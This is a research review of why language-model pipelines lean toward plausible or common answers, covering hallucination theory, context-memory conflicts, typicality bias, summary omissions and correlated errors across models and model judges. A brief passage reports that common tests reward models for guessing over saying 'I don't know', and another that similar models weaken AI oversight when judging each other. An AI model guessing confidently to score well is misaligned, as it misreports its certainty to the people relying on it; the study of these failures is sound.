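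Hu and colleagues also described pairs of similar scientists and added one fact that excluded one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models made many of these errors even when they answered direct questions about the relevant facts correctly, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain them all. The questions were built to mislead, so these rates are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary documents. The paper also offers a proof that a frequent association can outweigh the correct one, but the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

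Reasoning seems to help in general, but it can also backfire. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models do markedly worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard ones, and that explicit reasoning usually makes them more robust. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), however, describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without reasoning correctly answered that the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the condition as trivial and the infertility as temporary, and answered with the Fibonacci sequence.

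*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that models usually keep the original reasoning when someone changes a well-known puzzle. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), adults outperformed models on questions that look like famous riddles but have a literal answer, such as how a cowboy can arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday.

Models that read images also lean toward familiar answers. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, including animals with five legs, and the models gave the answer that fit the usual version 75.7% of the time. A simple classifier could tell four legs from five using the output of a model's image-reading component, so, as with "infidel", the information was present and the language model lost it later.

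### Plausible guesses

Sometimes the source doesn't contain the answer, or the answer depends on a fact that the training text barely mentioned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models will then produce plausible falsehoods even if all their training text was true. It attributes these errors to *pretraining*, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text.

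Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them into valid and false. Any pretrained model can serve as a sorter, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. In simplified form, the result is

writing error ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never produces a falsehood, but it fails to match the text, so its δ is large.

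For example, a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so if the training text never mentions the date, the sorter can do no better than chance, and its error is about one half. With one valid date and 364 false ones, the formula then implies a writing error of nearly 100%, so a model that names a date will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also expect that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

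Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than abstaining. If each wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would lose 0.125 points on average, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

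The argument explains why errors are plausible, but two stages can make different plausible errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A second stage that answered independently would rarely give the same wrong date, so comparing the two answers would expose most such errors. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. With so few distinct wrong answers, two wrong answers will often match. A missing dose is more like the second case. If a report omits the dose, every stage that guesses it, including extraction, will probably guess 25 mg.

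### One false rule or ten

Errors in the training text can also be concentrated or scattered. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, half with correct solutions and half with wrong ones. In one version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. In others, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules picked at random.

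Krestnikov then checked how often a model gave the correct solution a higher average probability per token than a wrong one. This *pair accuracy* was 47.0%, about chance, with one false rule and 90.1% with ten. The models appeared to reject falsehoods that contradicted one another, and an early version of the paper concluded that they did.

A second measure contradicts it. Krestnikov added up the probability of every wrong solution that the rules could produce and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The share fell from 47.9% with one false rule to 38.7% with ten. Krestnikov attributes part of the drop to the measure itself, which picks up more stray probability as it includes more wrong solutions.

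The rise in pair accuracy comes from wrong solutions splitting the probability, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half among ten wrong ones, each wrong solution gets about 5% and loses every comparison with the correct one. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about which solutions are true. Krestnikov no longer presents the experiment as evidence that models prefer true solutions.

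Other experiments in the paper found a smaller effect that persists under the second measure. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random errors and 48.8% against a single false rule. Against another kind of false rule, the correct solution had a 55.6% share, an exception for which Krestnikov has no tested explanation. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about larger products.

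Vote splitting still matters in a pipeline, because a stage often outputs only its most probable answer. When the 86-million-parameter models did this, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained on one false rule solved 35.5%. Scattered falsehoods in the training text can split the probability among many wrong answers and leave the correct one most probable, but a falsehood that many texts repeat in the same form can become the output. The next stage is also likely to make the same error.

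### Wording, facts, misconceptions and opinions

A widely repeated falsehood is only one kind of common content. Discussions of why errors lean toward plausible and common content often fail to distinguish four things that can bias a pipeline stage in different ways.

| What is common | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Probable wording | The model writes "infield" where the answer is "infidel". |
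| Typical facts | The model reports 25 mg, as in most trials, for a trial that used 2.5 mg. |
| Popular misconceptions | The model adds that patients can feel when their blood pressure is high. |
| Majority opinion | The model writes that a report's authors recommend the drug, as most experts do, when they advised against it. |

The cipher experiments concern wording, and the experiments with five-legged animals concern typical facts. The best-known test of misconceptions is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin and colleagues published in 2022. Krestnikov cites it as evidence that models reproduce falsehoods common among people. None of these tests establishes that a summary will attribute the majority's view to a dissenting author, which would require experiments with documents and opinions.

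The remedies also differ. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that several forms of later training reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. More knowledge of the world helps with misconceptions because they are false. It may not help with the dose, because 25 mg is the usual amount and a model that knows more about the drug may have a stronger prior toward it. Opinions may have no correct answer to learn. A gold label exists only for what a given source says, so an error means misreporting that source.

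### Preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare or rate answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text and that this makes models less varied. They call the tendency *typicality bias* and write the reward as

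reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the pretrained model) + noise

If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The estimate of α comes from comparing helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and raters had judged them equally correct. The estimate was 0.57 when one pretrained model supplied the answers' probabilities and 0.65 with another.

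The formula implies that, among answers of equal true quality, training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and then rescales the results. β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the pretrained one. Suppose γ is 3 (an invented figure) and the raters can't tell which dose is right because they haven't opened the report. The odds of 99 to 50 for the wrong dose become almost 8 to 1, and its probability rises from 66% to 89%. The chance that two independent runs both give the wrong dose rises from 44% to 78%.

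If the pretrained model had leaned slightly toward the correct dose, the same training would have made it more reliably correct. Typicality bias strengthens whichever answer the model already favoured, so its clearest effect is to make repeated runs less informative. In the derivation, an answer that raters recognise as wrong still loses reward for its lower quality.

Other work finds that trained models repeat themselves. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. Repetition alone doesn't show whether the repeated answer is a misconception or true.

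The effect isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match. It also reports that in some model families, the biggest loss of variety comes from an earlier phase of training on example answers.

Typicality bias may also come from sources other than human raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to simple prompts. All ten gave higher scores to more frequent English words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and seven did so even when it asked for the worst. The paper suggests that this preference comes from the pretrained models that reward models are built on. Models used as judges may have a similar bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that they tend to prefer text that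 is more predictable to them, but it leaves open whether predictability causes the preference.

### What would count against the account?

To test fairly whether errors follow a model's prior, a developer has to measure that prior before seeing the errors, for instance by asking the model for the dose with the report removed. This order matters because it is easy to call an error plausible after seeing it. In the cowboy question, the literal reading is the ordinary one, but a model that answers as if there were a trick also seems to be following a familiar pattern.

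If this account is right, a model's wrong answers should match the answer its prior favors more often than they match other plausible answers. If the prior favors 25 mg but a model that misreads 2.5 mg reports 5, 10 and 50 mg each as often as 25 mg, its errors on that item don't fit the account.

The model should also make fewer errors when the prior is weaker but the text is otherwise the same. One way to test this is to replace the drug's name with an invented one throughout the report. The dose would be as easy to read as before, but the model would have much less reason to expect 25 mg. If it made the same errors anyway, the prior for that drug probably wasn't causing them. Comparing typical and atypical reports couldn't isolate the prior's effect, because a report on an unusual trial may also be harder to follow.

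Clear evidence should outweigh all but the most extreme priors, so the "infidel" example does not fit the simplest version of the account well. The model had already written down the correct letters, and proper Bayesian reasoning would hardly have changed them. A model that changes them anyway is failing to use its evidence, and a sharper scan would not fix that.

Stages can also fail together for reasons unrelated to plausible content, such as the mishandled file path that stopped Gemini Flash 3, so a high phi alone is not evidence of a shared prior.

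## How far do extraction and summarisation errors lean toward the expected answer?

Extraction errors lean toward the expected answer less than the argument about priors might suggest. When a document plainly states a surprising fact, recent models nearly always report it, even if it contradicts what they learned in training. Priors matter more when the model has already given its own answer, or when the text also contains clues against the surprising fact. Summaries tend to underrepresent unusual views, but the measured effects are mostly small, and some of the omissions are unrelated to the model's priors.

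### Documents that contradict what the model learned

Researchers usually test extraction by giving a model a document that contains a false statement and asking about it. The gold label for extraction is whatever the source contains, so the model should repeat the false statement, even though that would be a mistake when answering general questions. The rate at which a model follows the document therefore measures its accuracy on atypical items.

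Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. The models answered first from memory, then again after reading one sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name. In a third version, the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and the false sentence followed as a new source that disagreed with it. Jeripity Venkata also sorted the questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, as a rough guide to how often the fact appeared in the training data.

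The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone, well-known subjects | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
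| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even on well-known subjects. The prior had a clear effect once a model had committed to an answer, and the effect was larger for well-known subjects in every model except Gemini, where it was slight. DeepSeek's figures in that version are low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

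Instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the sentence almost every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6% of the time and DeepSeek 71%. An extraction prompt is much closer to the document-only instruction. Pipelines also tend to start each stage in a fresh conversation, which avoids the problem of earlier answers, but running extraction and checking in one long conversation would bring it back.

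Suppose 10 of the agency's 200 reports use an unusual dose. If extraction followed the document 98.7% of the time on those reports, it would probably get all ten right. At Llama's rate of 72%, it would get about three wrong.

Real reports are harder than this test, though. The false sentence was short, appeared right beside the question and used nearly the same words, whereas a report may give the dose only in a table on page 14. The models also answered just 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so they often had no firm knowledge for the sentence to contradict. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work that found results from artificial conflicts don't transfer reliably to real documents.

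### What strengthens or weakens the prior

Smaller open models rely on memory more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average. The rate was 58% for countries' official languages but 7% for the founders of companies, partly because the smaller models often couldn't name a founder even without a false statement in the prompt.

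Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, presumably because they know more facts and have learned them more firmly. Of the 31 models, 17 also gave the memorised capital more often for countries that people mention frequently, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may know even rare facts so well that frequency stops mattering, or that the word counts they used poorly match Qwen3-32B's training data.

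Changes that should be irrelevant had effects just as large. Rewording the question changed the share of answers that Qwen3-14B gave from memory by 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, one model followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while some others followed it much less than before. So it makes little sense to quote a single rate at which a model favours its memory over the text. The agency would have to measure that rate with its own prompt and kind of report.

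A fluent passage that elaborated on the false claim had a more consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to follow the claim, with a median increase of 19 points. This may explain why two older studies that Jeripity Venkata compares reached different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept the memorised answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

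Replacing one name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. If a text names Lyon as the capital of France but then describes the Louvre and Notre-Dame, it still contains evidence for Paris. A model that answers "Paris" may be using that evidence, so not every such answer shows a prior overriding the source. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of the text, so his experiment doesn't test this explanation.

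*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents it is given. It used a program to replace the answer in a source text with an invented name, and reports that models kept the original answer in 33% to 47% of conflicts. These figures probably overstate how often models gave the original answer, because the scoring rule accepts an answer if the model gives it an average probability above 5% per token. The original answer could meet that standard even when the model would output the invented name. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5, are also fairly old.

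At least some models reject implausible claims more often. Llama 4 Maverick rejected the false sentence in 60 cases when it appeared alone. In most of those cases Llama could already answer correctly, but a few of the sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living American senator.

The number of sources matters too. Jeripity Venkata reports that Chen and colleagues (2022) found models gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time when they had 50 to 100 retrieved passages. When passages contradict one another, however, both Chen and Xie found that models tend to follow the one that agrees with their memory. For the agency, a report that gives the dose as 2.5 mg throughout should be fairly safe. The risk is greater if the methods section gives 2.5 mg but a typing error makes it 25 mg in the abstract, because the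 model can then choose the dose that matches its memory.

### Inflated totals that no model questioned

Current models sometimes rely too heavily on a document. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 text extracted from an office file, with amounts a thousand times larger than a person opening the file would see. All three reported the inflated total in all ten trials without questioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 compared the total with the individual amounts and concluded that it was right.

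This is good evidence that models do not routinely shift figures toward expected values, but weaker evidence about how they treat absurd figures. The individual amounts were inflated by the same factor, so the text was consistent, and a bill for 1,000,000 is possible. A model has a much stronger prior about the dose of a common drug. Li did not test whether a model would reproduce a dose of 25 grams for a drug normally taken in milligrams.

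The three models also made the same mistake without any shared preference for a familiar answer, because they all read the same faulty text. If the agency's software misread a column of figures in the trial reports, every stage that used its output could repeat the error, and the models would be more likely to do so because they follow the document closely.

### Features that are common but look distinctive

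Recognising that a finding is unusual is harder than copying it, because it requires comparing many documents. Maekawa, Iso and Bhutani (2025), in *The Rarity Blind Spot*, tested whether models could do this with sets of 10, 20 or 40 artificial documents. Each document was a résumé or news summary written as a list of features, such as a skill or a certificate. A program set how many documents would contain each feature. For each document, the models had to list the features that appeared in no more than a given share of the set.

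Maekawa and colleagues scored the lists with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the rare features and lists few others. The best reasoning models scored above 85% with 10 documents, but most scored below 60% with 40. Models that answered without reasoning averaged less than 30% across settings.

In the hardest setting, a feature counted as rare if it appeared in at most 8 of the 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model overall, but only 22.2% of the features it named in this setting were correct. Another 75.9%, or about 98% of its errors, were in the document but too common to count. The remaining 1.9% came from other documents.

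If the agency asked a model with this weakness to pick out the unusual trials, it could expect three or four ordinary results for every real exception. This is a serious problem, but it differs from replacing unusual findings with typical ones. The model labelled common features as rare, whereas a simple lean toward the typical would suggest the reverse.

Maekawa and colleagues compare the errors to base rate neglect, the human habit of ignoring how common something is. A prior could still play a part. A model might call a certificate distinctive because few people in the world hold it, even if half the applicants in the set do. The benchmark wasn't designed to separate that explanation from miscounting.

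Breaking up the task raised Gemini's F1 score by 65% relative to the original. Gemini compared each feature it had named with all the documents, one feature at a time. About 30% of the remaining features were still wrong, and the extra comparisons made the process slow and expensive. When features come from a fixed list, as they did here, an ordinary program could count them exactly.

### Minority opinions in public consultations

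A summary has to leave things out, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error. If 20 of 200 people hold a view, a fair summary might give it one sentence or a tenth of the space. Studies of minority opinions therefore tend to measure how well a summary covers each person's view, instead of scoring the whole summary against a gold label.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 American opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Several language models then summarised the opinions, and a small model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

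Self-described minorities got lower scores, by as much as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly dividing the opinions into two groups gave a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The two methods identified mostly different people. Some participants who thought they were in the minority had written ordinary comments, often uncertain ones, such as that more data was needed on tariffs. Another participant wrote an unusual comment about using AI to help ferment kombucha but did not claim to hold a minority opinion. A model might omit the first kind of comment from a summary because it is vague and the second because it is very specific, so either omission could happen without the model favouring the majority view.

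The scoring model is another source of doubt. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model but still modest. If it tends to miss unusual opinions in summaries, it will underrate the summaries that include them. Human ratings of the same minority and majority opinions would help show whether the gap comes from the summaries or from the scoring model.

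### Who disappears from parliamentary summaries

Omissions are easier to trace in parliamentary debates because each speech has a named speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise debates from the European Parliament. They then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary and compared it with the actual speech, which let them distinguish omitting a speaker from misrepresenting one. Ordinary similarity measures can miss this difference, because a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support may still use nearly all the right words.

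All five models represented speakers unequally in three respects:

- Summaries tended to exclude speeches from the middle of a debate.
- They represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully.
- They represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly by omitting them less often.

Only the difference between parties looks much like a preference for particular content, and its cause is uncertain. A speech's place in the debate is unrelated to how plausible it is. Models are known to make poor use of material in the middle of a long input, which would affect surprising and predictable speeches alike. Such errors can still be correlated. If the agency merged its 200 summaries in the same order every time, repeated runs would tend to neglect the same trials, so agreement between the runs would not show that every trial had been properly covered.

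Position doesn't always matter. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect, though its texts were short comments on a single question, which may be easier to combine than speeches.

Cunningham and colleagues told the models to give all speakers equal attention, but this did not reduce any of the biases. They also had the models summarise each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combine the results. This significantly reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, but the differences between languages and parties persisted. The agency's pipeline already summarises each report separately, so it may have some protection against order effects but not against the other biases.

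### Critics who disagree about a film

Newer models sometimes preserve disagreement when they summarise. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect, such as the plot. GPT-4.1 rated how well each summary preserved these contrasts, from 1 to 10.

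When prompted to fuse all the reviews into one summary, GPT-5 scored 6.7 and two Qwen3 models scored 6.7 and 6.4. Two small Llama models did far worse, at 1.2 and 3.3. The larger Qwen3 model's score fell from 6.4 to 2.7 when it had to answer a series of questions about the reviews before summarising them. How well a model preserves disagreement can therefore depend on how a developer sets up the task.

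Aghaebe and colleagues also tested a method in which one model labelled each review as positive or negative on each aspect, a fixed program combined the labels, and the summarising model only put the result into words. The Llama models' scores rose to 6.4 and 6.8, but GPT-5's fell to 5.1, so the method mostly helps models that can't combine the reviews well themselves. These scores come from one model rating other models' work, but the researchers also read summaries for 50 films themselves and saw much the same pattern.

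The fixed program also appeals to the agency because it can't omit a trial for being in the middle of the list or having a surprising result. Any bias toward typical findings would have to arise when a model labels the individual reports, and the agency can check each of those labels against its source.

### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also keep an unusual finding but drop the conditions attached to it. Aghaebe and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) as evidence that language models overgeneralise in this way. In the agency's case, a past result in adults over 80 might become the general claim that "the drug lowers blood pressure".

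When a summary leaves out the age group a drug was tested on, the model could be leaning toward the expected answer, because broad statements about what a drug does are more common than statements about one age group. It could also just be shortening the text. We can tell these explanations apart when the usual claim is the narrower one. Suppose doctors normally give a drug only to people over 80, but one trial tested it on adults of all ages. If a model's summary of that trial adds "in older patients", a preference for brevity can't explain the error, because the added words narrow the claim but make the text longer.

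### A hundred rounds of translation

A pipeline rewrites the same content several times, so small changes may accumulate. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having a model translate a short English text into another language and back, then repeat the process on the result for 100 rounds. The texts came from books, film scripts and BBC news, and the two main models were small: Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each new version into separate claims and checked them against the original.

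Accuracy fell in every language, and on the news articles it fell four or five times as fast through Thai as through French. A chain that used both models did slightly worse than either model alone through French, and its results were between the two through Thai.

One article was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the slab in the text only damaged the car. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

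Some of these changes, such as replacing pounds with dollars, fit a lean toward common content. Others don't, because cars rarely receive compensation and a rock hitting a car rarely causes an explosion. The example looks more like a mixture of familiar substitutions and plain mistakes, each of which carried over into the next round as fact.

The accuracy scores can't show whether errors lean toward the expected answer, because they measure how far a text has moved from the original, not the direction. If models lean toward expected content, chains that start from different texts should become more alike. Suppose one chain starts with a report of a 2.5 mg dose and another with 25 mg. If both usually ended at 25 mg, that would be evidence that the chains converge. If the doses changed equally often in both directions, it would look more like random drift. Mohamed and colleagues cite a closer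 test by Perez and colleagues (2024), which tracked properties such as positivity and length over repeated rewriting.

They also found that lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is, reduced the distortion, as did a stricter prompt that gave the model less freedom to depart from the text. Neither stopped it completely. A pipeline with three or four stages is much shorter than these chains and would normally use stronger models, so the early rounds are a better guide to how much distortion it might produce. After two rounds, the lorry story was still mostly intact.

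### A minority finding over three stages

Even a mild lean can shrink a minority if it acts at every stage. Suppose 20 of the agency's 200 trials, or 10%, found no benefit from the drug, and the other 180 found one. At extraction, summarising and merging, each remaining "no benefit" has a 10% chance of turning into "benefit", and no error goes the other way. The expected share of "no benefit" lines at the end is

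10% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.3%

That is 14 or 15 lines instead of 20.

If each stage instead loses 10% of all lines at random, the number of "no benefit" lines again falls to 14 or 15, but the number of "benefit" lines also falls, from 180 to about 131. "No benefit" lines still make up 10% of the total on average. Counting only the "no benefit" lines would not distinguish the two cases, although only the first misrepresents the balance of the evidence.

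Errors in the other direction make a large difference. If each "benefit" also has a 1% chance of turning into "no benefit" at every stage, the final share of "no benefit" is 9.7%, close to the correct 10%. The majority is nine times as large as the minority, so a much lower error rate changes almost as many labels. With a 10% chance of error in each direction, the minority's share would rise to about 30%. Relabelling errors shrink a 10% minority only if the error rate for its members is more than nine times the rate for the majority.

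With the rates of 10% and 1%, the minority share in a very long chain would settle at about 9%, whatever it was at the start. A telephone experiment could test for a common end state like this.

These figures assume that each stage makes its errors independently. If every stage instead errs only on the same two "no benefit" reports, perhaps because their abstracts emphasise a minor positive result, extraction relabels both and the later stages have nothing left to change. The minority's share then ends at 9% instead of 7.3%.

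## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies give the same wrong answers far more often than chance would explain. Using a different model for each stage is usually better than using one model throughout, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer the same questions or judge the same texts, so it applies best to a checking stage that redoes earlier work. Errors may overlap less between stages that do different tasks, such as extraction and merging.

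### Hundreds of models on the same exam questions

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and HuggingFace, to calculate how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer.

| | HELM | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
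| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Average same-wrong-answer rate | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Rate if wrong choices were random | 0.33 | 0.127 |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

The HELM figures match the rates of one third and 0.6 in the earlier two-stage example.

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Both models were wrong together on about 22% of all questions, and a developer who compared their answers would have caught almost none of those errors.

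In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The newest models, such as the October version of Claude Sonnet, were from late 2024. Kim and colleagues scored 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and subtracted their scores from the models' scores. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies.

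That figure probably overstates how alike the models' errors were. Both differences use the same human score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction. If the human scores were as noisy as the models', two models with unrelated errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also estimated how each characteristic of a pair of models affects the rate at which they give the same wrong answer, with the other characteristics held fixed. Coming from the same company raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which they could identify only on HuggingFace, raised it by 7.6 points. Models of similar size also gave the same wrong answer more often. For the résumés, coming from the same company had no clear effect.

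Accuracy had a larger effect on how often models made the same mistakes on HELM than on HuggingFace. According to the fitted equation for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the rate rises to 74%, and if both are one standard deviation less accurate, it falls to 52%. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raises the rate only from 40% to 45%.

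The company effects compare two different models from one company with two models from different companies. They don't measure how much a developer gains by replacing a second run of the same model with a different model, but that gain is probably larger. In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, for example, voting helped less when all the programs came from one model.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. Faulty answer keys could produce part of this pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined answers from 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Six of those questions were faulty, because the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right.

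Errors in a benchmark's answer key could make more accurate models look more alike, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models are marked wrong on the same 120 of 1,000 questions. On 30 of these, the official answer is wrong and both models gave the correct one. On the other 90, both models are wrong, and they give the same wrong answer half the time. Their measured agreement is 75 out of 120, or 63%. Suppose two better models are both wrong on only 30 questions and again give the same wrong answer on half of them. With the same 30 faulty questions included, their measured agreement is 45 out of 60, or 75%, although their real errors are no more alike.

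Faulty questions can't explain most of the overlap, though. Bradley considers them exceptions, and even the least similar pair among the 37 models matched more often than random choice would predict, by about three standard deviations. The median pair exceeded that prediction by 13 standard deviations.

### A measure that combines both kinds of overlap

Phi doesn't measure whether two models' wrong answers match, and the same-wrong-answer rate doesn't measure how often both models fail. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure that accounts for both. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure includes agreement on correct answers, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

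It also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. Suppose one model gives 25 mg a probability of 51% and 2.5 mg a probability of 49%, while another gives them 49% and 51%. Their most probable answers differ, but their probabilities are nearly the same, and if they sample their answers from these probabilities, they could easily give the same wrong dose. A measure based only on final answers would miss this similarity.

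Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the result doesn't depend on a single measure. But their measure needs answer probabilities, and Kim and colleagues recommend it mainly when those are available.

### Judges that share the errors they score

Shared errors also distort scores when one model's answers stand in for gold labels. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counted another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. The resulting error in the score is

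judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 700 correctly, including 650 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 150, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers. The weaker model then scores 74% (650 + 90 out of 1,000), although its true accuracy is 70%.

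A stronger model scores below its true accuracy. If it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge also answers 770 of those correctly, the judge rejects the other 130 correct answers. Both are wrong on another 70 questions, and the judge accepts the 42 wrong answers that match its own. The model therefore scores 81%, although its true accuracy is 90%.

Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, and that some greatly overrated models from their own company. If the agency used a stronger model's answers to score its extraction stage, it would tend to underestimate the stage's error rate.

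### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

A pipeline can also have several models vote on each item. Correlation reduces the value of those votes in the same way that it reduces the value of extra documents in an average. The *effective number of votes* is how many independent judges would give an average with the same variance. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of phi,

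effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × phi]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people.

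Phi averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five judges alone would be equivalent to about 1.96. At the same average correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56.

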